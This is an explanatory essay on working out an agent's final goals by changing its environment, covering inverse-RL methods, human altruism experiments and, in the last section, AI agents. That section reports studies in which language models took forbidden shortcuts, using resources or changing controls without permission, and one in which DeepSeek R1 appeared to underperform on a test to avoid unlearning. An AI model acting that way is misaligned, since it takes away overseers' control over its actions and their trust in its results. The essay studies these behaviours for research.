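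Following the rule, the experimenter opens the door and sets the effort of fetching the key at 0.5. A method that only counted the remaining hypotheses would rate 0.9 equally highly, since either effort separates two agents that never make mistakes. But at 0.9, an agent that likes the key gains only 0.1 by fetching it and might easily not bother. At 0.5, either agent would lose 0.5 by making the wrong choice, so its behavior is a more reliable sign of what it wants.

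The rule is less suitable for finding very weak final goals. If the key's own worth were either 0 or 0.01, the regret could never exceed 0.0025, and the experimenter would nearly always have something with larger regret to investigate. Ignoring such a small difference is sensible if the experimenter aims to act on the agent's behalf. An experimenter who wants to know whether the agent cares about keys at all should instead shrink the set of possible rewards, because many different rewards may remain even when the largest regret is zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the average of the remaining rewards then produces the best behavior in every available environment.

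A maze experiment illustrates the rule. The maze has three goal squares, each with a reward of 1, and strips of lava with a reward of −1. The agent walks to the nearest goal. If the maze is fixed, it always walks to the same one, so the observer never learns about the other two, however often it watches. The program added obstacles that led the agent to a different goal each time. After three mazes and two walks in each, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Random obstacles did worse, and in a second version of the maze the program still hadn't found all three goals after eight random layouts.

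Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested a version for more complex tasks, using a maze with continuous movement and three simulated bodies, where they could change the body's build and the gravity. Each method saw 50 demonstrations from trained programs and was then scored in 10 new environments, on a scale where random behavior gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
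|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (a one-legged body) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer (a chain of segments) | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments was better than using one in almost every comparison. The benefit of choosing them deliberately, rather than picking them at random, is less certain. Random selection scored slightly higher on two of the tasks, and the differences on the other two are not large compared with the variation between runs. In Swimmer, a program that copied the expert's movements scored 130, apparently because the same stroke worked in every version. When one policy suits every environment, an observer who only wants to predict behavior doesn't need to know the reward.

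### Choosing by information

In 2026, Villin and colleagues, including two of the regret rule's designers, returned to choosing environments by information, but counted only information that matters in some available environment. For each environment, their program estimates how sharply the agent's behavior would respond to a small change in each aspect of the reward, then divides this by how much it has already learned about that aspect. It picks the environment with the highest ratio. Because these estimates are unreliable at first, the program first tries the environments in turn.

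With 100 random mazes to choose from, a version without this warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as a program that took the mazes in turn did after 100. In the randomly generated worlds described earlier, where some environments were much more alike than others, it fell short of the best possible result by 0.126 in its worst new environment, compared with 0.165 for the regret rule. When all the environments were about equally different, the two fell short by 0.029 and 0.033. An experimenter whose options are all about equally different can therefore take them in turn.

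The program often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. An open maze with its goals walled off shows whether the agent cares about anything else, though Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed such mazes as uninformative. If the agent wanders evenly over the remaining squares, they must all be worth the same to it. The equivalent in the hall is to take the treasure away and see whether the agent drifts toward the key. This inference depends on an indifferent agent spreading its choices evenly, but a person with nothing to do might stand still, or pick up the key out of boredom.

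In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) also choose the scenarios they expect to be most informative. Earlier methods mostly collected one action in one state at a time from a person, while theirs collects longer demonstrations. They tested it on simulated grids.

### When the assumptions fail

Binary search is fast, but it can't recover from a mistake by the agent. If the agent in the room worth 0.7 slips in environment 7 and gambles, the search discards everything above 0.5 and ends up between 0.4375 and 0.5, even if the agent makes no further mistakes. To reduce this risk, the experimenter can run each environment three times and use the majority result. If the agent slips 10% of the time, independently on each run, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But repetition doesn't help if the agent makes the same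 mistake every time.

An agent that doesn't plan far ahead makes mistakes of that kind. If it looks only one step ahead, it may leave the key on the table with the door locked, even though it badly wants the treasure. An experimenter can choose environments to measure this too. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated behavior to find the planning tasks that reveal most about how far ahead an agent plans and how much it remembers, and reports that no single task was best for every purpose.

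All of these methods also combine behavior from several environments, so they assume that the agent wants the same things throughout. If the agent tires of treasure by the tenth environment, the observer may find no reward that fits all of its behavior, or may find one that fits but that the agent never had. The experimenter can check for such a change by repeating the first environment at the end. If the agent acts differently the second time, it has changed, but it may have learned the layout better rather than changed its goals.

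Both the experimenter and the agent have to know the environment's dynamics. A mouse in an unfamiliar maze will explore before it heads for the food, and an observer could mistake this for a lack of appetite. The mouse needs practice in each new maze, so a plan with few environments can still take a long time. *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes adaptive experiments that weigh the information expected from a task against its demands, such as the time participants take to respond.

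### Trials with people

In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how far people depart from ideal behavior by having 200 online workers move to a given square in small mazes. The assumption that people take a shortest path predicted 71% of the moves in a held-out test, while a model trained on other workers' moves predicted 84%. Some of the 29% of moves that the shortest-path assumption missed may have belonged to equally short routes, but the trained model's success shows that many of the departures were regular enough to predict.

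Kasumba and colleagues then redesigned 30 mazes so that people heading for different goals would take different paths as early as possible, and tested them on another 200 workers. People's goals were easier to recognize in mazes designed with the trained model than in the original mazes or in mazes designed for ideal agents. An experimenter who plans for an ideal agent may therefore choose an environment that makes a real agent's goals harder to recognize than they need to be.

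*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows people pictures, so the environments don't have to be built. The program generates a scene, such as a street map with different surfaces, and computes the route a robot should take under each of several possible rewards. It then searches for the scene and pair of routes for which the person's preference would be most informative about the reward. The researchers asked 25 people six such questions for each of two tasks and measured how closely the inferred reward matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

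| Task | Chosen scenes | Random scenes | Fixed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying coffee across a table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivering food through streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

These figures are medians. In the coffee task, the difference between chosen and random scenes was not statistically significant. People's answers also show what they want a robot to do, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

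People may act differently if they know that someone is trying to infer their goals. In *Showing versus Doing*, 60 online workers did a task with a reward at one of three places. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, and others earned one if a partner who saw their moves could work out where it was. The paper's model predicts that people will sometimes walk in loops to make the goal clearer. An observer who didn't know that a loop was meant as a signal might conclude that the person wanted something along the way.

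In all three studies, the researchers told people what to aim for. This let them check the inferred goals against the instructions, but they did not test whether a well-chosen series of environments can uncover a goal people already had.

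## What have experiments on human motives found by removing the need for an action?

Psychologists and economists have also tried to uncover the goals people bring to the laboratory. In the best-known attempt, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his collaborators have asked since the early 1980s whether people ever help someone for that person's own sake. Psychological egoism is the view that all final goals are self-interested. Altruism, in this debate, means having another person's welfare as a final goal.

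Helping often benefits both people, so it fits either an altruistic or a selfish motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retells a story in which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave money to a beggar. When asked why, Hobbes said the gift relieved the beggar's distress and also his own distress at seeing it.

### How Batson reasons from helping to motives

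In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article written from Batson's side of the debate, explains why researchers have to infer people's final goals from behavior. They can't observe goals directly, and people asked why they helped often don't know their final goals or won't admit them. But when one act could serve either of two final goals, the act alone doesn't reveal which goal the person has. Researchers therefore change the situation so that the act is no longer the best way to reach one of the goals. If people still act, the researchers rule out that goal.

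The article's example is a student who seems interested in a subject but may only want a good grade. If the interest lasts after the student gets the grade, it must have some other source.

The grade may still have been one of the student's reasons, though. As with the agent that keeps fetching the key after the door is open, persistence shows only that it wasn't the only one. That is enough to refute egoism, since a single final goal that isn't self-interested would do so, but only if the researchers have removed every self-interested reason to help. Removing one reason at a time can mislead, as it did with Louis and his bomb. Someone who would help either to escape an upsetting sight or to avoid looking callous will still help when researchers remove just one of those reasons.

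### Elaine and the electric shocks

Batson, Duncan and colleagues published an early test in 1981, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Student participants watched a recording that they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while doing a task. Elaine was working with the researchers. After two trials, she said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. An assistant suggested that the participant might take her place, and the experimenter asked whether the participant was willing.

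The researchers varied how easily participants could escape. If they refused to help, some would have to watch eight more trials, while others could leave.

They also varied empathy, which Batson uses to mean feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness toward someone in need. He separates these from personal distress, such as feeling upset or alarmed. Participants received a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled out. The researchers had written her answers to be either very similar to the participant's own or very different, because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them. If a participant's favorite magazine was *Cosmopolitan*, Elaine's might be *Seventeen* in the similar version and *Newsweek* in the different one.

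The egoistic hypothesis was that people help to end the unpleasant feeling of watching someone suffer. If so, they should leave when leaving is easy, because they can end the feeling that way without taking any shocks. Batson's hypothesis was that empathy gives people the final goal of relieving the other person's need, which leaving would not achieve. Both hypotheses predict that participants who feel little empathy will tend to leave when leaving is easy.

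| Empathy and escape | Prediction if people help to end their own distress | Prediction if empathy produces altruism | Share who helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, difficult escape | high | high | 64% |
| Low empathy, easy escape | low | low | 18% |
| High empathy, difficult escape | high | high | 82% |
| High empathy, easy escape | low | high | 91% |

The hypotheses make different predictions only for the last row, where the result favors Batson's. The low-empathy rows provide a check on the method. Helping fell by 46 percentage points when those participants could leave, so the offer of escape removed a reason that mattered to some people.

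Each group had only 11 participants, so the difference between 82% and 91% is one person. With groups this small, a real drop of 15 percentage points in the high-empathy condition could go undetected. But In-Mind counts more than half a dozen experiments on escape with consistent results.

In one variation, the pattern did not hold, as Batson and colleagues had expected. They told participants that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful." Even people who reported a lot of empathy now tended to leave when they could. They may have seen helping only as a means to ending their own distress, or they may have cared about the victim for the victim's sake but cared more about avoiding pain. In the second case, they would be like an agent that values the key at 1 and leaves it on the table because fetching it carries a penalty of 3.

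### Does leaving the room end the distress?

The main objection to these experiments is that leaving the room may not end a person's distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of walking away from your own mother when she is in grave distress. Most people would expect to keep thinking about her. If high-empathy participants expected to keep thinking about Elaine, egoism also predicts that they would help her whether or not they could leave.

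This objection fits the results well, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a participant values ending all of the distress at 10 and taking the shocks at −4, so helping is worth 6. Leaving avoids the shocks but removes only some of the distress. A participant with little empathy may expect leaving to remove 90% of it, which is worth 9, and so will leave. One with a lot of empathy may expect it to remove only 20%, which is worth 2, and so will help. If escape is difficult, both will help, because watching eight more trials brings no relief. Both participants are purely selfish, yet they behave as Batson's hypothesis predicts in all four conditions.

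To answer the objection, researchers needed to vary how easily people could stop thinking about the suffering. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, did this in two experiments, varying both participants' empathy and how easy they thought it would be to put the victim's suffering out of their minds. If people with more empathy help more only to stop the distressing thoughts, they should no longer help more when they expect the thoughts to go away anyway. In both experiments, participants with more empathy helped more even when psychological escape seemed easy.

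That result is evidence against the idea that empathy leads to helping only because people want relief from distressing thoughts. Such relief may still play a part. Based on their first experiment, Stocks and colleagues suggest that psychological escape may be an important separate motive for helping, so some people may have wanted both to help the victim and to stop thinking about the victim.

Batson's chapter *Premature Release of the Prime* adds that, according to some research, leaving the room did bring psychological escape in the original experiments. If so, the selfish pair in the example doesn't describe the participants very well, because those with a lot of empathy could also have expected leaving to make them feel better.

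### Removing other selfish reasons

People may also help because they fear what others will think of them if they don't. Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this in 1986 with notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet Arnold. Participants read the notes and then unexpectedly got a chance to befriend her. Those who agreed said how much time they would spend with her over the next month.

In one version, the researchers removed nearly every way for anyone to find out about a refusal. Participants believed that nobody else would read Janet's notes, they returned their answers in sealed envelopes, and Janet would hear about the offer only if they accepted it. In the other version, the experimenter read the notes and Janet learned of any refusal. Participants with more empathy offered more help in both versions. If fear of disapproval explained why empathy leads to helping, empathy should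 have made a difference only in the second.

A helper may look forward to feeling proud, and an experimenter can't make pride impossible, so rewards need a different kind of test. In 1988, Batson and colleagues separated the helper's success from the victim's relief. They told participants that they would probably do a simple task that would spare another student some electric shocks. Some participants then learned that, by chance, they wouldn't do the task after all. Some also learned that, also by chance, the other student wouldn't get the shocks anyway. The researchers measured everyone's mood before and after.

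Someone who wants the pride of having helped should feel better only after doing the task for a student who still needed it, while someone who wants the student to be spared should feel better however that happens. The moods of participants with a lot of empathy followed the second pattern. This experiment gave people the outcome without the action, like handing the agent the treasure at the start. An observer who only watches whether the agent stops can't tell from this what it wants, but here the researchers could also ask people how they felt about getting the outcome.

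According to In-Mind, more than 30 experiments have tested Batson's hypothesis against selfish explanations, and the results have consistently supported it. Even Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), who went on to propose a rival explanation, were especially impressed that the hypothesis had survived so many such challenges.

Sealed envelopes don't remove the fear of divine punishment, however. Many people believe that a supernatural being knows what they do and may punish them for it. If they also believe that punishment for not helping is more likely when they feel empathy for the person in need, they have a selfish reason to help Janet in both versions of the experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a plausible egoistic explanation that nobody has systematically tested. Researchers could begin by comparing believers with nonbelievers. If empathy increased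 private helping just as much among people who expect no divine punishment, fear of such punishment couldn't be the general explanation.

### Did the experiments change only empathy?

Making Elaine similar to the participant may increase a sense of "oneness" with her as well as empathy. Cialdini and colleagues suggested that people help because of this oneness, and that empathy only accompanies it. They measured oneness by asking people to choose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles represented the relationship, and to rate how readily they would use the word "we." In three studies, oneness predicted helping and empathy had no separate effect.

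Helping would be selfish if people confused the other person with themselves, but choosing two overlapping circles hardly shows that someone believes they are the same person as Elaine. A 30-year-old who saves for her old age is acting for herself because she will be the 70-year-old who gets the money, whereas someone who has a lot in common with Elaine knows that they are different people. Batson and colleagues also found problems with the methods of the three studies, and the effect of empathy reappeared when they ran two experiments without those problems.

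Another doubt concerns the instructions that many experiments use to vary empathy. In the Janet experiment, participants in the high-empathy group were asked to imagine how the writer felt, and those in the low-empathy group were asked to read the notes as objectively as possible. In a preregistered online study of 680 people, McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) found that imagining the other person's feelings may do little or nothing to increase empathy, while the instruction to be objective lowers it.

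The high-empathy group may therefore show how people ordinarily react, while the researchers have dampened that reaction in the low-empathy group. Asking people to be objective might also reduce helping in other ways, such as by making them think that the experimenter wants them to stay detached. A third group without any instructions would help to separate these effects. This doubt doesn't apply to the 1981 experiment with Elaine, which varied similarity instead of instructions. McAuliffe and colleagues also strongly confirmed the link between empathy and helping, which is reassuring because most of the earlier experiments were small.

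### Where the debate about altruism stands

Batson tested six egoistic explanations. In a 2011 book, he tentatively concluded that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for the evidence. In *Altruism*, Stich, Doris and Preston-Roedder (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded more cautiously that they had made "illuminating progress" without resolving the debate. Stich and Doris also co-wrote the encyclopedia's entry, which describes the objection about psychological escape and treats the experiments by Stocks and colleagues as a good answer to it.

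Part of the disagreement is about what would count as selfish. Stich and colleagues find some desires hard to classify, such as having the final goal of being the one who relieves a friend's suffering, and conclude that egoism and altruism are somewhat vague. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, classifies such desires by asking who has to benefit for the desire to be fulfilled. In one example, Nate sees Brenda trapped under a car and immediately wants to get her out himself. His desire is partly about himself, but it can't be fulfilled unless Brenda benefits, so May counts it as altruistic. Milhouse, who wants to steal a kiss from Lisa, can get what he wants whether or not she benefits, so May counts his desire as egoistic.

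May uses this distinction against Sober and Wilson, who had argued that some selfish explanations still fit Batson's results. One of these is a modified version of the idea that people help to relieve their own sadness. May argues that this explanation, once spelled out, is incompatible with egoism, so no further experiment is needed to rule it out as a selfish explanation.

Ruling out every selfish explanation would not establish altruism, because people may also help in order to uphold a moral principle, such as fairness. Batson calls this motive principlism and says there is no clear evidence either for or against it as a final goal. People may also want to follow the many other norms they have learned from their culture. A person who helps Janet because "one should help lonely students" has neither self-interest nor Janet's happiness as a final goal. To test for this motive, a researcher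 might let a lonely student find friends some other way and see whether the participant still feels that she ought to have offered to help.

Some helping may have no final goal. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) argue that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping brought rewards in the past, or from an innate tendency that was useful to their ancestors. Such a habit can continue after the rewards stop, so we can rule out present rewards and still not know whether past rewards trained the behavior.

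Studying young children makes it less likely that a long history of rewards explains their helping, but doesn't rule it out. Warneken and Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothespin an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy and receive no reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these children may have been rewarded for helping before, or may want approval. Warneken and Tomasello also found evidence that rewarding 20-month-olds for helping makes them less inclined to help afterward. If so, a reward can change the motive an experimenter is trying to measure, and removing the reward may not restore the original motive.

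### Donations that may never reach the charity

The experiments on helping remove one suspected reason at a time, whereas Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, make all the consequences of a choice less likely at once. They ask whether people care only about the consequences of a moral choice, or also about making the right choice regardless of them. They call the second motive deontological, after the view that people have duties that don't depend on consequences.

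In the laboratory experiment, people decided how much of a sum of money to give to an aid organization and sealed their decision in an envelope. A public random draw then determined whether the experimenters opened the envelope or shredded it. Participants knew the probability in advance. A shredded decision was never read and had no effect on the money.

One might expect a person who cares only about consequences to lose interest as the chance of shredding rises. But both the benefit to the charity and the cost to the donor shrink in the same proportion, so the best choice stays the same. Let d be the donation, p the probability that it takes effect, and u(d) how good the donor finds its consequences. The part of the donor's expected utility that depends on d is

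$$p\,u(d)$$

Multiplying u(d) by a positive number doesn't change which d makes it largest. A donor who cares only about duty won't change the donation either, because duty requires the same choice at every p. Only a donor with both motives will change it. If b(d) is how good the donor finds the choice itself, that donor maximizes

$$p\,u(d) + b(d)$$

As p falls, the consequences matter less but the choice itself matters as much as before, so the donation moves toward what duty requires. For example, a donor with $10 might give $2 if only consequences mattered and $6 if only duty mattered. If u(d) = −(d − 2)² and b(d) = −(d − 6)², the best donation is (2p + 6)/(p + 1), which is $4 if the decision is sure to count, $4.67 if the chance is one in two, and $5.64 if it is one in ten.

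In the laboratory, people became 50% more generous as their decisions became more hypothetical. In an online experiment with more participants and much lower probabilities that a decision would take effect, generosity rose by 33%. The online experimenters could see every decision, including those that never took effect, so participants may have been more concerned throughout about looking good to them.

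Giving more when the gift is less likely to count is evidence of mixed motives only if nothing else explains it. A donor might want the charity to get $3 on average. If the charity gets nothing when the envelope is shredded, this donor has to write down $3 when p is 1 and $6 when p is one half, and a sense of duty could produce the same pattern. So Chen and Schonger added a condition in which the charity received the full sum if the decision didn't take effect. A donor aiming at an average of $3 should now give less as p falls. If the full sum is $10 and p is 0.8, the charity already gets $2 on average from shredded envelopes, so the donor would write down only $1.25. Chen and Schonger report that their data rule this motive out. The time people took to decide also suggests that they weren't just thinking less carefully about choices that were unlikely to count.

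Some of the donors may still have had a selfish reason. Choosing to give $6 lets people think of themselves as generous, and it costs them little on average if the shredder will probably destroy the envelope. The value of that self-image would be part of b(d), just like a sense of duty. Donors who fear divine punishment also have a reason to be generous even when the money won't reach anyone, because they believe God sees the choice. The design therefore separates caring about the choice from caring about its effect on the money, but it doesn't separate altruism from egoism.

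The proof also assumes that a person won't prefer gamble A to gamble B if, for every possible outcome, B offers at least as good a chance of doing at least that well. This is weaker than assuming that people maximize expected utility, but someone who violates the proof's assumption might change their donation without having any sense of duty.

Chen and Schonger mention a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Other researchers found that people were more likely to sign up as bone marrow donors if they belonged to ethnic groups whose members were less likely to be called on to donate. People may feel a duty to sign up and act on it more readily when they are unlikely to face surgery. But people who sign up can later change their minds, and the groups may differ in other ways, so the envelope experiment provides much better evidence.

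### Paying to keep a decision

The right to make a decision is often useful because it lets people get the results they prefer. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people also value that right for its own sake.

In their experiment, one player had the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed. The player could hand the decision to a partner, who might prefer a different project. Before learning what the partner would do, the player stated the minimum effort they would require from the partner to hand over the decision. At that level of effort, the player should find keeping the decision and giving it up equally attractive.

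Keeping the decision and handing it over each amount to a gamble, with known chances of known payments. In a second part of the experiment, the researchers offered people these gambles on their own, with no decision to keep or hand over, and asked how large a sure payment each person would want in place of each gamble. If people had cared only about money, they would have valued both gambles equally. Instead, they valued the gamble from handing over the decision about 17% more on average, which means they had demanded a better gamble before they would give up the right to decide.

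Suppose a player would accept 100 points in place of the gamble she gets by keeping the decision, but would give up the decision only for a gamble she values at 117 points or more. The right to decide is then worth 17 points to her. Her dislike of risk can't easily explain the difference, because the same person valued both gambles.

The observer in the hall unlocks the door, which leaves the key on the table but makes it useless. Bartling and colleagues do the reverse by giving people the material results of having the right without the right itself, and then seeing what value is missing. Both methods separate a thing from its uses, but the second also measures in money what the thing is worth apart from them.

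The price people put on a decision right doesn't show why they want it. They may enjoy power over the partner, dislike having others decide for them, or want their results to depend on their own actions (self-reliance). In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) separated these motives in experiments in France and Japan. Participants in both countries placed a significant value on control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive behind it. If people want a decision right for the sake of self-reliance, the right may be a means to that end, so valuing it above the money it brings doesn't show that they want it for its own sake.

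### How many rival ends each design excluded

How many explanations each experiment can exclude depends on what the researchers changed. In the table, an explanation is excluded if it can't account for the results on its own.

| Design | Number excluded | Explanations excluded | Explanations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaine, with easy or difficult escape | 1 | Getting away from the sight of suffering | Stopping distressing thoughts, avoiding disapproval or guilt, feeling proud, following a principle |
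| Stocks and colleagues | 1 | Stopping distressing thoughts | Avoiding disapproval or guilt, feeling proud, following a principle |
| Janet, with public or private refusal | 1 | Avoiding other people's disapproval | Avoiding guilt or divine punishment, feeling proud, following a principle |
| Batson's experiments together | 6 | The egoistic explanations that Batson had tested by 2011 | Divine reward or punishment, moral principles, other norms, habit |
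| Chen and Schonger | 3 | Caring only about the donation's consequences, aiming at an average donation, saving mental effort | Duty, self-image, divine reward or punishment |
| Bartling and colleagues | 1 | Wanting the decision right only for the money it brings | Power, independence, self-reliance |

The counts aren't directly comparable, because "the donation's consequences" covers a whole class of goals. Chen and Schonger didn't have to list everything a donor might want the money to do, since shredding the envelope prevents all of it. Batson had to think of each selfish reason before he could remove it, so a new one, such as fear of God, can put the conclusion in doubt again even after 30 experiments.

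## What does the method show when applied to AI agents?

Testing a program avoids some of the difficulties of testing people, because the experimenter can change its whole environment and restart it as often as necessary, with no memory of earlier trials. In an early demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Aiming for the coin and aiming for the end would have earned the same reward during training, so the reward did not favor learning one goal over the other.

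An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it was pursuing coins.

Moving the coin also did not show whether the agent wanted to reach the wall at the end or just to keep going right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it every one of the 114 times it got there. They also found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Varying the environment can therefore shape which goal an agent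 learns, as well as help an observer identify that goal.

Another of their games had keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to pursue keys as a final goal, not just as a means of opening chests.

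### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues placed GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, in their grid with the key and the door. They drew the grid in text, with a letter for each object, and told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole grid, so it had no reason to carry a key in case a door was hidden.

When a locked door was in the way, the model took the key in all 100 runs. When the door was removed, it took the key in 17% of runs. By the disappearance argument, the model took the key mainly to open the door. The test could have missed a weak preference for keys themselves, because fetching the key usually took extra steps.

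A third grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, so the model could collect the key without a detour. It took the key in 67.3% of runs. A tendency to collect keys that is too weak to cause a detour could still affect which of two equal routes the model takes.

To tell whether the key affected the model's route, however, researchers need to know how often the model would have gone that way without it. The model might usually go right before going up, and the key might happen to lie on that route. Researchers therefore need to test the model on an identical grid without the key. If it took the same route there half the time, the key would account for about 17 percentage points of the original rate, but if it did so 65% of the time, the key would account for only about 2.

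Arghal and colleagues ran the model on a matched grid without the key, but they list its key pickup rate there as not applicable and don't give the share of runs that followed the same route. They report that paths with and without the key shared 65.6% of their squares on average, and take this as a sign that the key changed the model's behavior. But the model chooses its moves partly at random, so two runs on the keyless grid would also differ, and the 65.6% should be compared with the overlap between such runs. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

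They also rotated and mirrored ordinary grids and found no significant change in performance. A model could still have a favorite direction, because choosing right over up when both are equally good isn't a mistake, so the model would score just as well on a rotated grid.

### A goal, a distraction or an error?

There are several possible explanations for the 17% of runs in which the model fetched a key with no door to open. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the task. The model may also have misapplied its instructions, which explained at length how keys work and stressed that it had to pick up the key before it could open a door. Or having the key may have been one of its final goals.

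On the grid without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were toward the key, including moves in runs where it never picked the key up. The key looks more like a distraction than a goal, since an agent that wanted it would normally go on to pick it up. But fewer than 3% of the model's moves were wrong, and random mistakes would also often have taken it closer to the key.

Further changes could separate these explanations. If the researchers called the key a pebble and kept the rules the same, any association with games should fade. If they told the model that the key had no use on this grid, a misapplied instruction should no longer affect its behavior. If they put a short wall between the route and the key, an agent pursuing the key would go around the wall, while a distracted one would probably drift toward the key and then continue to the goal. Until someone runs these tests, the remainder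 is weak evidence of a final goal.

### Useful, useless and necessary shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) applied the same logic to more realistic work in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten language models seven computing tasks of the kind a remote assistant might do. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, which typically meant using resources or changing controls without permission. They ran each model three times on each of eight versions of every task, for 1,680 runs in all.

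The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report most of their results as differences between versions, and the counts below follow from those differences.

| Version of the task | Shortcut | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | forbidden, useful | 4 |
| The model is under observation | forbidden, useful | 6 |
| Vague rules | unclear, useful | 14 |
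| Critical stakes | forbidden, useful | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | forbidden, useful | 3 |
| Permission given | permitted, useful | 17 |
| Permission given, but no benefit | permitted, useless | 1 |
| Approved procedure blocked | forbidden, necessary | 37 |

The best test compares the two versions that permitted the shortcut, because the shortcut helped the model in only one of them. When it didn't help, the model used it in 1 run instead of 17, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. The shortcuts evidently had little appeal to the model apart from their usefulness, unlike the key, which it kept collecting in 17% of runs.

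Blocking the approved procedure had the opposite effect, raising the use of a forbidden shortcut from 4 runs to 37. Even then, the models avoided the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, which usually meant not finishing the task. The prohibition worked like a penalty for taking the key, and it deterred most models.

Raising the stakes made almost no difference, but this is only weak evidence that the models cared little about the outcome. The approved procedure was open in those versions, and models finished the task in 98.9% of runs where it was open, so even a model that cared a great deal about the outcome had no need for the shortcut. Raising the stakes while the procedure was blocked would have been more informative.

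A review of the recorded runs confirmed 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, the model had tried the approved procedure first, and in 78 it wrote something that connected the shortcut to the task. In two of the three doubtful cases, both from runs with the procedure blocked, the scoring software seems to have wrongly counted reading a file as changing it. Removing these two would lower the count of 37 to 35.

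The models behind these totals differed widely. Two Gemini models from Google account for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The disappearance argument doesn't apply to those two, and it is hard to apply to any other single model because each had only 21 runs per version.

In a follow-up, the researchers ran the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts had been most common. With the approved procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they could instead finish by filing a report that the procedure was blocked, they took the shortcut in only 4 of 18. Adding this option resembles unlocking the door, because it gave the models another way to complete the task. But a reminder not to break the rules also reduced the number to 4, so the reporting option may have worked partly by reminding the models of the rules.

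All of this suggests that the shortcut was a means to completing the task. Completing the task may also be a means, for instance to pleasing a grader. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, current models that try to please a grader probably do so without any further aim, though there is probably a continuum between wanting approval for itself and wanting it for something else. To find out whether an agent completes the task to please a grader, a researcher would have to separate finishing the task from being graded well, as Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level.

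### When a change of wording changes too much

Experimenters often vary a language model's environment by editing text, and changing a few words can alter several things at once. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) draw on more than 20 environments they built. They recommend studying behavior that has several plausible causes and that a model's training doesn't already make likely. What the user wants should be clear to the model, the setting should be realistic, and nothing in it should suggest the behavior under study. In one of their weaker designs, the model found a note telling it to leave a file out of its report and explaining how this would benefit it, so a model that left the file out might only have been following the note.

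The main example from Kroiz and colleagues is an arithmetic test. The model was given a file stating that if it scored above 50%, its developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn what it knew. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In its written reasoning, R1 often quoted a line about wanting to determine whether it could be deployed and concluded that the user wanted a low score, though from the scores alone it looked as if R1 were failing on purpose to protect itself. Kroiz and colleagues rewrote the materials in two ways to clear up what the user wanted, and low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to the rate at which R1 failed by accident.

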